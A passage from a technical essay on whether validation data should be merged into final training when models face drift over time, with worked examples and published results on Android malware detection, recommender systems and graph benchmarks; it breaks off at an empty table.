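Another remedy is to keep only a small, late part of the data out of the final training. The evaluator could choose the settings on all six validation months, train the final model on January 2019 to May 2020, and set the threshold on June 2020. The training data would then end one month before the test instead of six, but the threshold would be less precise. If the benign apps are spread evenly, June has about 3,000 of them, and a 0.5% false positive rate means only 15 false positives. The standard error of the measured rate is about 0.13 percentage points, compared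 with 0.05 when all six months are available. A stricter limit on false positives would need a longer period for setting the threshold.

### What software does by default

Some researchers may use merged training without deciding to. *GridSearchCV*, a tool in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, tries combinations of settings and scores each on held-out data. By default, it then trains a new model with the best settings on all the data the user passed to it.

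This is also true when the user specifies which examples are for training and which are for validation. Galli (2025) asked about this case on the scikit-learn mailing list, in *when fold is not an integer, how does refit work?*, and the reply was that the final fit uses all the data. So a researcher who passes in the apps from 2019 and early 2020, with a split between the two periods, gets merged training unless they turn the option off. If they also pass in the test months, the final model will be trained on those too.

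A researcher who writes the search by hand and keeps the best model from it is using holdout training. "We tuned the settings on the validation set" can describe both holdout and merged training, so a paper also needs to state which data the final model was trained on. The validation score doesn't show which was used, because it comes from models that had not trained on the validation data, even when the tool returns a model trained on the training and validation data together.

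### Is merging standard practice?

Alam and colleagues call merging standard in "temporal domain generalization", the study of models that must work on data from later periods than their training data. They cite only *Wild-Time*, the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, to support this. The benchmark's main design refits the model after tuning but does not add a later validation period to the training data.

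Yao and colleagues choose settings by holding out a random 10% of the examples from each training period, or 20% for the two hospital tasks. They train a model on the rest, score it on the held-out examples, and repeat this three times with different random samples. Then they train the final model on "the entire training set".

In the headline task, the training years are 2012 to 2015 and the test years are 2016 to 2018. The benchmark's published split puts 11,826 headlines from 2015 in the training part and holds out 1,313, so the models trained during tuning already use data from the last year before the cut-off. Merging in the held-out headlines gives the final model about 11% more data from the same four years. On Drebin, by contrast, merging adds 44% more apps, all newer than any in the original training set.

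The final *Wild-Time* models may not train on the held-out headlines. Yao and colleagues also use a held-out 10% to measure accuracy on the training years, and the result would be too high if the model had trained on those examples. "The entire training set" may therefore mean only the other 90%. In either case, the training data run up to the cut-off both before and after the refit.

*Wild-Time* is therefore a precedent for training on data right up to the cut-off, and probably for refitting once the settings are chosen, but not for merging a separate, later validation period. One benchmark is also not enough to establish a standard practice. Scikit-learn's default is better evidence that refitting is common, though not that it is common with dated data.

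## Why does holdout training tend to understate deployed accuracy?

Holdout training fits a model on fewer and older examples than an operator would use at the cut-off. Both differences usually raise the model's error, so its score tends to underestimate deployed accuracy. The score can also be too high. In the worked example below, it is three points too low under steady drift, but about three points too high if the drift is temporary.

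### Splitting the gap in two

Suppose the labelled data run from month 1 to the cut-off $c$, and the last $v$ of these months are the validation period. Write $h_{a:b}$ for the model trained on months $a$ to $b$, always with the same settings, and $e(h)$ for its error in the test period. The gap between holdout and merged training is

$$G = e(h_{1:c-v}) - e(h_{1:c})$$

If $G$ is positive, holdout training understates the accuracy of a model trained on everything up to the cut-off.

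Merging changes two things at once, because the training data then end $v$ months later and also cover $v$ more months. To separate the two, the evaluator can train one more model on the most recent $c-v$ months, $h_{v+1:c}$. This sliding-window model has as many months of data as the holdout model, but its data run up to the cut-off. Adding and subtracting its error gives

$$G = \underbrace{e(h_{1:c-v}) - e(h_{v+1:c})}_{\text{lag effect}} + \underbrace{e(h_{v+1:c}) - e(h_{1:c})}_{\text{size effect}}$$

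The lag effect is the improvement from moving a window of fixed length forward to the cut-off. The size effect is the further improvement from adding back the oldest $v$ months. Either effect can be negative.

On the Drebin data, the sliding window would run from July 2019 to June 2020. If the 2019 apps are spread evenly over the year, the window would hold roughly 42,900 apps, compared with 45,489 for holdout training, because the 2020 months have slightly fewer apps. An evaluator who wants equal numbers could start the window a little earlier.

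### A boundary that moves steadily

Suppose each app has a single feature, a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and is malicious if the number exceeds a dividing point. The dividing point is 0.30 in month 1 and rises by 0.01 a month, reaching 0.48 in month 19. The learner has enough data to determine each training month's dividing point exactly, and it places its own cut at their average. It mislabels every app between its cut and the test month's dividing point, so its error rate equals the distance between them.

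| Training | Months | Cut | Error in month 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 1–12 | 0.355 | 12.5% |
| Merged | 1–18 | 0.385 | 9.5% |
| Sliding window | 7–18 | 0.415 | 6.5% |

The gap of 3 points is the sum of a lag effect of 12.5 − 6.5 = 6 points and a size effect of 6.5 − 9.5 = −3 points. The size effect is negative because the data from months 1 to 6 move the cut back towards the old boundary. Extra data normally compensate for this by reducing sampling noise, but this learner has no sampling noise.

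With a drift of $d$ points a month and a validation period of $v$ months, the lag effect is $dv$ and the size effect is $-dv/2$. The gap is therefore $dv/2$, which does not depend on the length of the training period. Shortening the validation period from six months to three, with the cut-off unchanged, would halve the gap to 1.5 points.

The gap also stays at 3 points as the models age, although it becomes a smaller part of the total error. By month 36 the dividing point is 0.65, so the holdout model misclassifies 29.5% of apps and the merged model 26.5%.

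How the gap divides into lag and size effects depends on which intermediate model the evaluator inserts. Suppose it is a model trained on a random two-thirds of the apps from each of the 18 months. If every month has the same number of apps, this model has as many training examples as the holdout model and the same mix of ages as the merged data. Its cut is 0.385 and its error is 9.5%, so the lag effect is now 3 points and the size effect is zero, while the total gap is unchanged.

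The sliding window is more useful to an operator deciding whether to discard old months, while the random sample is better for measuring how much the number of examples matters. A statement such as "most of the gap comes from lag" means little unless the intermediate model is specified.

### A change that does not last

Now suppose the dividing point is 0.40 in every month except 13 to 18, when it is 0.50. Holdout training uses months 1 to 12, places its cut at 0.40 and makes no errors in month 19. Merged training places its cut at 0.433 and has an error of 3.3%. The sliding window places its cut at 0.45 and has an error of 5%. The lag effect is therefore −5 points. The size effect is about +1.7 points, because including the old months now improves accuracy.

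If the dividing point had stayed at 0.50 in month 19, the holdout model would have misclassified 10% of apps, the merged model 6.7% and the sliding-window model 5%. The gap between the holdout and merged models would have been +3.3 points instead of −3.3. The first 18 months are the same whether or not the dividing point stays at 0.50, so the training and validation data alone can't determine which method will do better. Earlier cut-offs offer some guidance because they show how often past changes lasted.

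Merged training can produce the better model even if part of the change reverses before the test month. The validation period supplies a third of the merged data, so the merged model's cut lies a third of the way from the training months' average to the validation months' average. This cut is closer to the true dividing point than the holdout model's cut whenever more than a sixth of the change survives into the test month. In this example, the holdout model would be better only if the dividing point fell back below about 0.417. This tolerance for partial reversal is one reason why holdout training usually understates deployed accuracy.

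These figures assume a learner that averages the monthly dividing points. A learner that minimised its training errors would place its cut at their median. In the reversal, 12 of the 18 months have a dividing point of 0.40, so its merged cut would also be 0.40 and merging would do no harm, but merging would also bring no benefit if the change lasted. A decision tree falls somewhere between these two learners because it makes many separate decisions. If one combination of features occurs mostly in the validation months, those months can determine its label even though they supply only a third of all apps.

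Both lasting and temporary changes occur in real data. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, examined fifty years of US earnings and found that the best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education in 1983. In sixteen years of US flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons and the changes did not last. Adding the latest months to the training data should therefore help more reliably with earnings than with flight delays.

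Baranovski also proves limits on how far a validation score can be, in either direction, from the error of a model refitted on the latest months. The limits depend on the total variation distance between months, which is the largest difference between two months in the probability of any single event. In the moving-boundary example, this distance is 0.01 for neighbouring months. The holdout model's average error on months 13 to 18 is 9%, and the refitted sliding-window model's error in month 19 is 6.5%. The limits only guarantee that the refitted model's error is between 0% and about 19.5%, so they do not show that a holdout score is pessimistic.

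### When to expect an understatement

Holdout training understates deployed accuracy if the lag effect and the size effect add up to more than zero, and if the operator will really deploy a model trained up to the cut-off. In practice, this requires that:

- trustworthy labels for the validation months arrive before the final training, since otherwise the deployed model will have a training lag of its own;
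- enough of any change between the training and validation months lasts into the test period;
- the validation months improve the model by more than any damage from a poorer final fit, for example because the chosen settings do not suit the larger dataset.

Holdout training can understate deployed accuracy even without drift. If all months come from the same source, the lag effect is zero on average, and the size effect is usually positive because more examples mean less sampling noise. Merging adds 44% more apps on Drebin, which would reduce the part of the error due to sampling by about 17% if that part is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. The reduction would be about 31% if it is inversely proportional to the number of examples, as in some easier problems.

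Some kinds of drift have no lag effect either. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) studies linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, under squared error. It considers data whose noise grows over time, and data whose inputs change while the true weights stay fixed. In both cases the best model stays the same, so old examples are still useful and training on the whole history gives the lowest sampling error. This holds only if the model can represent the true relationship. If an analyst fits a straight line to a curve, the best line depends on where the inputs lie, so a change in the inputs alone makes the old line worse.

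A rise in error between the validation and test periods is weak evidence of a lag effect, because the later months may be harder for every model. Comparing two models on the same test months avoids most of this problem, but noisy labels can still shrink the measured gap between them. If 10% of test labels in the moving-boundary example were wrong at random, the measured errors would be 20.0% and 17.6%, a gap of 2.4 points instead of 3.

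A model of random drift gives a sense of what happens on average. In *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) treat each month's data as a random distortion of one common distribution. Many small, unpredictable changes make some kinds of example more common that month and others rarer. The distortions of neighbouring months have correlation $\varphi$, and in the simplest version, distortions $k$ months apart have correlation $\varphi^k$.

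Let $W^t$ be the distortion in month $t$, and $\beta_t$ the weight of that month in training, with the weights adding up to 1. When sampling noise is negligible, the average excess error in month 19 is proportional to

$$E\Big[\big(W^{19} - \sum_{t=1}^{18} \beta_t W^{t}\big)^2\Big]$$

Excess error here means the error above that of the best model for month 19. Giving equal weight to every training month, and taking the variance of each distortion as 1, the formula yields these values:

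| Training | Unrelated months ($\varphi = 0$) | Strongly related months ($\varphi = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout, months 1–12 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Merged, months 1–18 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Sliding window, months 7–18 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

Merged training is better on average in both columns. When months are unrelated, its advantage is tiny and comes entirely from the size effect. When months are strongly related, the lag effect is 0.46 and the size effect is −0.07. Merged training can still do worse in individual histories, as it did with the temporary change. The formula applies to smooth loss measures, such as those many classifiers minimise in training, but not directly to the share of wrong labels.

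### How much of the past is worth keeping?

The sliding window beat merged training in the moving-boundary example, which raises the question of how long the window should be. Theorists have studied this since the early 1990s. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, summarise the standard answer for a learner that uses the latest $r$ examples. Up to constant factors, the error above that of the best available classifier is at most

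$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}} + r\Delta$$

The first term is sampling noise, which falls as $r$ grows. Here $\nu$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of possible classifiers is. It equals 2 for a single cut that may have the malicious apps on either side. The second term is the error from drift, where $\Delta$ is the largest change from one example to the next. The best $r$ is proportional to $(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$, and the resulting error is proportional to $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$.

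Suppose 1,000 apps arrive each month while the boundary moves by 0.01, so that $\Delta$ is 0.00001 per app. With all constants set to 1, the best window holds about 1,700 apps, or less than two months' worth. If the boundary moves a tenth as fast, the best window holds about 7,900 apps, or eight months' worth. These lengths are only illustrative because the theory doesn't specify the constants. Their ratio is more informative, since it shows that drift ten times slower justifies a window about 4.6 times as long.

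Flexible models need longer windows. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, bound a model's error by the sum of three parts:

- the error that remains because the model is too simple to represent the truth;
- sampling noise;
- the distance between the current data and the most different month in the training window.

In one of their examples, a small wave is added to a straight-line trend that drifts by $\eta$ per period. The best training window is proportional to $\eta^{-1/2}$ for a linear model, which misses the wave, and to $\eta^{-3/5}$ for a flexible model that can fit it. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and constants set to 1, the best window is 100 periods for the linear model and about 250 for the flexible one. When drift is fast enough, the linear model is more accurate despite missing the wave, because it can learn from recent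 data alone.

The third part of these bounds also helps to explain the two examples above. Holdout and merged training both include month 1, which is the most different month under steady drift, so a bound of this kind favours merged training for its extra examples. In the reversal, the validation months are the most different, and only merged training includes them.

Capponi and colleagues also found cases where less history was better when they predicted the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. They trained one random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the latest 64 months and another on the full history. In several years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003, the 64-month forest did better in at least half the industries. During the period's three recessions, even a linear model trained on 64 months beat the full-history forest in more than half the industries.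 The difference between the two forests is evidence of a negative size effect in those years. The recession result is less clear evidence because the type of model also changed.

After a sudden, lasting change, the share of data from before the change matters more than the age of that data. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) considers a window of $s$ observations, with only the latest $d$ coming after the change. The share of outdated data is $1 - d/s$, and the drift part of the paper's bound on squared error grows with the square of that share. If a lasting change comes at the start of a six-month validation period, holdout training uses only outdated data, while two-thirds of the data in merged training are outdated, so the drift part is four-ninths as large for merged training. When the change is small, the best window starts slightly before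 it, because a few outdated examples add little bias and still reduce noise.

Theoretical bounds can also lead to windows that are too short. Many bounds measure drift by the largest change in error for any model in the class, including poor models that no learner would choose. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Brock and Nagler instead measure how far the best model moves, and show that slow movement adds only a squared, and therefore much smaller, term to the error. For a linear model with ten features, a steady drift of 0.001 per observation and constants set to 1, the older approach gives a window of about 100 observations and theirs gives about 215, so an operator who followed the older approach would discard still-useful data.

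### Choosing a window when the drift is unknown

These formulas require the speed of drift, which an operator rarely knows. Mazzetto and Upfal give an algorithm that doesn't need it. The algorithm starts with the latest example and repeatedly doubles the window. At each step it compares the latest $r$ examples with the latest $2r$ by finding the classifier whose error rate differs most between the two sets. If that difference is small enough to be sampling noise, it accepts the longer window. Otherwise it stops and keeps the shorter one.

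With two classes, ordinary training can find this largest difference. The algorithm flips the labels in the newer half of the $2r$ examples and searches for the classifier with the fewest errors on the combined set. A classifier that makes few errors on this set agrees with the old labels and disagrees with the original new ones, which is a sign of drift.

With high probability, the chosen window is as good as the best one chosen with knowledge of the drift, up to a constant factor and a very slowly growing term. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. But the proof uses large constants, such as a factor of 21 on the sampling term, so the guarantee describes how the error scales, but an operator can't use it to choose how many months of data to keep. The largest difference is also hard to compute exactly for many kinds of classifier.

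The adaptive algorithm can do much better than a rule based on the speed of drift when changes cancel out. In one of the paper's examples, the labels in two small intervals flip back and forth, so each step changes the data by $\Delta$, but no past distribution is more than $\Delta$ from the latest one. A rule that assumes steady drift uses a short window and guarantees an error of order $\Delta^{1/3}$. The adaptive algorithm can use the whole history, and its guaranteed error approaches order $\Delta$ as the history grows. If $\Delta$ is 0.001, the first guarantee is 0.1 and the second approaches 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

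But the guarantee applies to the distribution of the latest training example, not next month's, so adapting quickly to recent data helps only if the recent change lasts. In the reversal, with enough apps in each month, the algorithm would detect the change at month 13 and keep a window mostly from the 0.50 months. An error-minimising learner would then set its cut at 0.50 and misclassify 10% of apps in month 19, which is worse than either holdout or merged training.

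Later work refines the method. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) addresses the simpler task of learning how often each category occurs, and estimates the sampling error from the data instead of assuming the worst case. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single window with wavelets, which describe a sequence by its differences over short and long stretches of time. This method discards differences small enough to be noise and reconstructs the latest value from the rest. For classification, it needs one training run, whereas the number of runs the doubling algorithm needs grows with the logarithm of the sample size, but its error guarantee is looser by a logarithmic factor.

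Baby and colleagues tested how well the estimators tracked a changing number, using artificial sequences of 500 noisy values. On a smoothly oscillating sequence with known, low noise, the mean squared error was 0.511 for Mazzetto and Upfal's method, 0.068 for the simplest wavelets and 0.007 for smoother ones. On a sequence that jumped at random between 0 and 1, with the noise level unknown, the differences were much smaller and the simplest wavelets did worst. The tests did not involve training classifiers.

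The same paper concludes that adding training examples from a different distribution makes a model worse. However, it proves only that an upper and a lower limit on the loss never fall as the share of such examples grows, and the loss can still fall for a while between two rising limits. The proof also assumes unlimited data and perfect training, which removes the sampling noise that extra examples would normally reduce. It therefore covers the harm that old months can do in the size effect, but not the benefit.

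### Weighting months instead of dropping them

A window gives each month either full weight or none. Jeong and colleagues derive the best weights under their model of random distortions, and several common practices are special cases. When sampling noise dominates, it is best to weight all examples equally. When drift dominates and correlations follow the simple $\varphi^k$ pattern, most of the weight goes to the latest month, and the rest is spread evenly. A slightly more complex correlation pattern gives weights that decline exponentially with age.

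These weights show how much useful information holdout training can lose by discarding the validation months. Under equal pooling of 18 equally large months, the six validation months carry a third of the weight. If drift dominates and $\varphi$ is 0.8, the formula for a long history gives the latest month about 81% of the weight and the six validation months together about 87%.

Jeong and colleagues tested the method on the yearbook photographs in *Wild-Time*. They took networks trained in eleven ways and used weighted data to fit a new final layer for each. Average accuracy rose for ten of the eleven and fell slightly for the other. With ordinary training, it rose from 80.9% to 84.0%. Some of the gain may come from refitting the final layer rather than from the weights. In a second test, they predicted the next day's volatility for 15 stock market indices, updating the model every week.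 Their weights beat equal pooling and a fixed window of ten weeks, but did only about as well as ordinary exponential weights.

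## How large is the difference in published experiments?

Alam and colleagues compared holdout and merged training on the Drebin and APIGraph data and found that merging usually raises F1 by 3 to 21 percentage points for Android malware detectors trained once. Few other researchers report both scores for the same split. The closest comparison outside security is on recommender systems, where the effect of retraining on the validation data ranged from a large gain to a clear loss.

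### Six malware detectors

Alam and colleagues compared random forest, a support vector machine (SVM), XGBoost and three neural networks. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain network of fully connected layers. The supervised contrastive classifier (SCC) is trained to classify apps and also to place apps with the same label close together in its internal features and apps with different labels far apart. The hierarchical contrastive classifier (HCC), which Chen and colleagues designed, also places apps of the same malware family closer together than apps of different families. It is the only one of the six methods that needs family labels.

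The table gives each method's mean monthly F1, in percent, after the researchers removed duplicate apps. Each score is an average over five training runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Drebin, holdout | Drebin, merged | Gain | APIGraph, holdout | APIGraph, merged | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 33.2 | 41.5 | 8.3 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 14.5 |
| SVM | 33.8 | 46.6 | 12.8 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 3.4 |
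| XGBoost | 47.3 | 59.5 | 12.2 | 65.2 | 69.0 | 3.8 |
| MLP | 40.9 | 53.6 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 63.0 | 6.0 |
| SCC | 37.3 | 57.4 | 20.1 | 57.0 | 66.2 | 9.2 |
| HCC | 35.8 | 56.7 | 20.9 | 62.6 | 66.0 | 3.4 |

The MLP and SCC have the same holdout score on APIGraph, probably because of a copying error. Their false positive rates (1.67%), false negative rates (49.9%) and all three standard deviations are also identical, and two different networks are unlikely to agree on six numbers by chance. It is unclear which method the numbers belong to, because the F1 is close to what the MLP scored on the data with duplicates, but the false positive rate is closer to the SCC's. The gains for both methods are therefore uncertain.

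On Drebin, the gains are large enough to change how an operator would judge a detector. In a month with 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign apps, the holdout version of XGBoost would, at its average error rates, catch 366 of the malicious apps and raise 66 false alarms. The merged version would catch 479 and raise 35. Both kinds of error fall, so the improvement does not come simply from flagging more apps. Both also fall for the random forest, the SVM and the MLP. For the HCC, merging increases the number of malicious apps caught from 265 to 495, but it also increases false alarms from 76 to 94.

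XGBoost's improvement on APIGraph is partly a trade of more false alarms for fewer missed malicious apps. The merged model would detect 657 malicious apps instead of 584 and raise 145 false alarms instead of 120.

### Why is the gain smaller on APIGraph?

Excluding the MLP and SCC, the average gain is 13.6 points on Drebin and 6.3 on APIGraph. One possible reason for the difference is the length of the test, which is 18 months on Drebin and 66 months on APIGraph. Merging cuts the mean training lag, the time since the newest training example, by six months on both datasets. That is a 39% reduction on Drebin, from 15.5 months to 9.5, but only 15% on APIGraph, from 39.5 months to 33.5.

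This explanation works only if the benefit of fresher data fades as the model ages. Under the steady drift of the moving-boundary example, the merged model kept its three-point lead however long the test lasted. If the lead instead halved every year, perhaps because malware eventually appeared that neither model could detect, the average lead over 66 months would be about 41% of the average over 18 months, close to the 46% in the data. The match is only suggestive, because the one-year half-life is an assumption. A direct check would compare the two models over the first 18 test months of APIGraph, but Alam and colleagues plot monthly scores only for merged training.

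The random forest doesn't fit the explanation, as it gained more on APIGraph than on Drebin. The two datasets also cover different years and malware families. APIGraph's grouped features are meant to protect against change, so old training data may harm a detector less.

The number of added examples cannot explain the smaller gain on APIGraph. Before deduplication, merging enlarges the training data by 78% on APIGraph and by 44% on Drebin, so if only size mattered, APIGraph would normally gain more.

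The lag and size effects cannot be separated in the gain on either dataset, because Alam and colleagues did not train a sliding-window model. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) isolated the training lag on tabular data by leaving the validation and test sets unchanged.

### A case where merging lowered the score

Leaving out the two comparisons with the doubtful row, merged training scored higher than holdout training in 21 of the remaining 22. The exception was the SCC on the APIGraph data with duplicates, where F1 fell from 70.4 with holdout training to 66.1 with merged training. This result contradicts Alam and colleagues' statement that merging "consistently enhances performance".

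The fall may be partly due to chance. Across five runs, the standard deviation was 2.9 points for holdout training and 2.8 for merged training, so the difference between the means has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 4.3-point fall is 2.4 times that. This would be fairly strong evidence of a real fall if it were the only comparison, but it is weaker because this was the worst of 22 results.

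The two error rates suggest another cause, the alarm threshold. The merged SCC raised false alarms on 1.06% of benign apps, compared with 1.79% for the holdout version, but it missed 43.8% of malware instead of 35.3%. With a lower threshold it might have matched or even beaten the holdout version, but F1 at a single threshold can't show whether it would have.

### Random seeds and duplicates

Neural networks can give very different results from one training run to the next, and duplicates make this much worse. In January 2021, 348 of the 385 malicious apps in the Drebin data had exactly the same features, so a detector that mislabels one of them mislabels all 348 and misses at least 90.4% of the month's malware.

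Alam and colleagues trained the MLP five times with merged training and identical settings. Two runs had F1 scores of 93.7 and 94.0 for that month, and the other three had 21.4, 24.6 and 24.8. The best and worst runs differ by 72.6 points, which is enough to move the average over all 18 test months by four points. This one set of features could therefore affect the result more than merging did for the SVM, XGBoost or the HCC on APIGraph after duplicates were removed.

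In a milder case, 190 of the 488 malicious apps in APIGraph for November 2015 were identical, and the scores of all the models dropped. A reader of the monthly chart could easily mistake such a drop for sudden drift.

Duplicate apps also widen the gap on Drebin, where the average gain from merging is 19.5 points with duplicates and 14.5 without. A likely reason is that some test apps have copies in the validation months, which the merged model trains on.

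In July 2020, the first test month, about 37% of the distinct feature sets among the malware had already occurred in the training or validation periods. Counting each distinct set once leaves 9.96% of the month's malware, and removing those that had already occurred leaves 6.30%. Only sets that first appeared in the validation months would give merged training an advantage, and the figures don't show how many did. Different settings may also account for part of the larger gain, since the researchers tuned each method separately on the two versions of the data.

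After duplicates are removed, variation between random seeds can't explain the gains on Drebin. XGBoost gains 12.2 points and the HCC gains 20.9, while both have standard deviations below one point in either kind of training. On APIGraph, however, the HCC scores 62.6 after holdout training and 66.0 after merged training, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.8. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a researcher who trained each version only once would see the holdout version score higher about one time in seven.

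The SVM has a standard deviation of zero in every experiment because its training involves no random choices, but that doesn't make its result more certain as a forecast. Repeating a run with new seeds captures only the randomness in training, since all five runs use the same cut-off, the same apps and the settings from a single search. Each dataset has only one cut-off, so the six gains on Drebin all reflect the same change between 2019 and the test period. A different starting month could produce a larger or smaller gap for all six methods at once.

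All these gains were also measured on detectors that learn nothing after the cut-off. The gains are much smaller when detectors learn from newly labelled apps every month.

### Recommender systems

*Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison in another field, sequential recommenders, which use the order of a person's past purchases, ratings or views to predict the next item. The experiments cover eight datasets and three kinds of neural network. In the main design, the earliest 90% of all interactions fall before the cut-off, and the rest are test data.

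The researchers measure performance with NDCG@10, or normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten recommendations. When there is one correct next item, a list gets

$$\text{NDCG@10} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\log_2(r+1)} & \text{if the correct item is at rank } r \le 10\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A correct item scores 1 in first place on the list, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. The published figure is an average over users, and it is often low because the system has to pick the right item out of thousands.

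When a user has several interactions after the cut-off, the evaluator must also decide which of them the system should predict. Gusak and colleagues regard the "successive" option as the most realistic. In this option, the system predicts each later interaction in turn, using everything the user did before it, and the evaluator averages the results for each user. Predicting only the user's last interaction takes less computation.

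They then compare several ways of setting aside validation data:

- Global temporal validation withholds all interactions after an earlier date, like the validation period in malware detection.
- User-based validation withholds the complete histories of 1,024 randomly chosen users. The training data from everyone else run up to the cut-off.
- Last-item validation withholds each user's final interaction before the cut-off.
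- Leave-one-out uses each user's very last interaction as the test and the one before it as validation. It has no common cut-off, so the network may train on events that happened after a test interaction.

The table shows how retraining on the combined training and validation data affects SASRec+, a transformer-based network. Diginetica covers 152 days of online shopping, and Amazon Beauty covers about twelve years of product reviews. The first three rows use the successive option. Leave-one-out tests on different interactions, so its scores are not comparable with the rest.

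| Validation data | Diginetica, before and after | Change | Amazon Beauty, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global temporal | 0.149, 0.160 | +7.4% | 0.022, 0.040 | +81.8% |
| User-based | 0.159, 0.158 | −0.6% | 0.040, 0.040 | 0% |
| Last item | 0.147, 0.129 | −12.2% | 0.036, 0.039 | +8.3% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.181, 0.157 | −13.3% | 0.059, 0.065 | +10.2% |

With global temporal validation, retraining helped in every case shown. When the test used only each user's last interaction, the gains were 4.6% on Diginetica and 54.2% on Amazon Beauty. These percentages are relative to the score before retraining, whereas the F1 gains above are in points. The 82% gain is a rise of 0.018 from a very low starting value, and rounding alone makes that percentage uncertain by about six points either way.

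The user-based results help to explain the 82% gain on Amazon Beauty. The network validated on held-out users scored 0.040 before any retraining, the same as the global temporal network after retraining. It had already trained on interactions up to the cut-off and lacked only the histories of about 5% of users. Most of the 82% gain therefore seems to come from restoring the newest data, which global temporal validation had withheld from training.

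On Amazon Beauty, last-item validation withheld about 21,500 interactions, more than the roughly 17,800 withheld by global temporal validation. Yet before retraining, the network trained with last-item validation scored 0.036, compared with 0.022 for global temporal validation. The number of missing interactions can't explain this difference, but their dates can, since last-item validation withholds interactions from many different years. This is better evidence for a lag effect than the malware results, but it isn't conclusive, because the settings and the stopping point for training were also chosen separately under each validation method.

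Global temporal validation created a lag of about two months on Amazon Beauty and ten days on Diginetica. The gain was smaller on Diginetica, where the lag was shorter, but the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

Gusak and colleagues do not explain why retraining lowered scores under last-item validation and leave-one-out. They used early stopping, so a badly chosen length for the final training could have lowered some scores. That alone would not explain why scores fell under these two methods and not under the global temporal one.

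### Which validation data predicted the test results best?

Settings that do well on validation data should also do well on test data. To check this, Gusak and colleagues trained more than 300 combinations of network and settings and compared their rankings on the two sets of data. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 if half the pairs are in opposite orders.

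For NDCG@10 on the successive test, tau averaged 0.83 over the eight datasets with global temporal validation that also used the successive option, 0.82 with last-item validation, and 0.80 with user-based validation. These differences are small, since a tau of 0.83 means that 91.5% of pairs were in the same order and a tau of 0.80 means that 90% were.

The choice of interaction to predict mattered much more. When global temporal validation used only each user's first interaction after the validation date, tau fell to 0.59. When it treated all of a user's later interactions as one set of correct answers, tau fell to 0.44. The first interaction is unusual because the cut-off date often falls in a pause between visits. On the Amazon Beauty test data, the median time since the user's previous interaction was 100 days for the first interaction after the cut-off, but two days for all interactions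 after the cut-off, which the successive option includes.

Global temporal validation thus chose slightly better settings on average, while user-based validation left a better network without retraining. Retraining removed most of the difference between the two methods. On Amazon Beauty, the network from user-based validation scored almost twice as high before retraining, but both methods reached 0.040 afterward. On Diginetica, the two methods reached 0.160 and 0.158 after retraining.

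### New data as input, without retraining

A recommender can also use recent data without training on it. In the experiments by Gusak and colleagues, even the network that had not been retrained received each user's latest interactions as input at prediction time, so only its weights were out of date. A malware detector cannot do this, because it judges each app separately.

*Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) measures how much such input can help. One of its tasks is to predict which researchers will write papers together. The models train on collaborations up to 2017, use those from 2018 for validation and predict those from 2019. The score, Hits@50, is the share of real collaborations that rank in the top 50 against 100,000 random pairs of researchers who did not collaborate.

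The benchmark tests two graph neural networks, GCN and GraphSAGE, which describe each researcher partly through their collaborators. Giving the trained networks the 2018 collaborations as extra input, without retraining, raised GCN's score from 44.75% to 47.14% and GraphSAGE's from 48.10% to 54.63%. A model can therefore still have access to the validation data under holdout training, and a paper should state whether it used those data as input.

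Adding the 2018 data also changed the ranking. Node2Vec, which learns a separate description of each researcher from the graph of collaborations, scored 48.88% and was ahead of both networks until they received that data. GraphSAGE then scored almost six points higher than Node2Vec, but Node2Vec was not rerun with the newer collaborations, so the second comparison is unequal.

### When fresher data make no difference

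*Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) reports a case with almost no lag effect. The task is to find anomalies in risk assessment, where human inspectors say new patterns appear from time to time. One design trained a new model on each block of 10,000 examples and tested it on the next 2,500. The other trained one model on the first block and used it for all five test blocks. The average F1 was 0.87 in both designs.

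Every model had the same number of training examples, so the comparison measures the effect of age almost by itself. The first test block is the same in both designs, so the results could differ on only four blocks. The old model's score declined slightly on the last two, and the paper suggests that retraining might help there. The data are also far more balanced, with 55% of examples in one class and 45% in the other, than malware data, where a few missed families can lower F1 sharply.

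In *Wild-Time*, Yao and colleagues also compare ordinary models with models trained on data from all periods, including the test years. On satellite images, the ordinary model averaged 54.1% accuracy over the later periods, and the model trained on all periods averaged 57.8%. In the worst period, their accuracies were 46.0% and 52.0%. This difference is not an estimate of the gain from merging, because no operator could train the second model at the cut-off. It roughly indicates how much accuracy fresher data could add on that task, which is much less than the HCC gained on Drebin.

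### Does the choice change which model wins?

Even if holdout scores are too low, they could still rank methods correctly, but the malware results on this are mixed. The table below gives Kendall's tau, calculated from the averages published by Alam and colleagues. For APIGraph without duplicates, it omits the two methods with identical holdout rows.

| Data | Best with holdout | Best with merged | Pairs that change order | Tau |
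|---|---|---|---|---|
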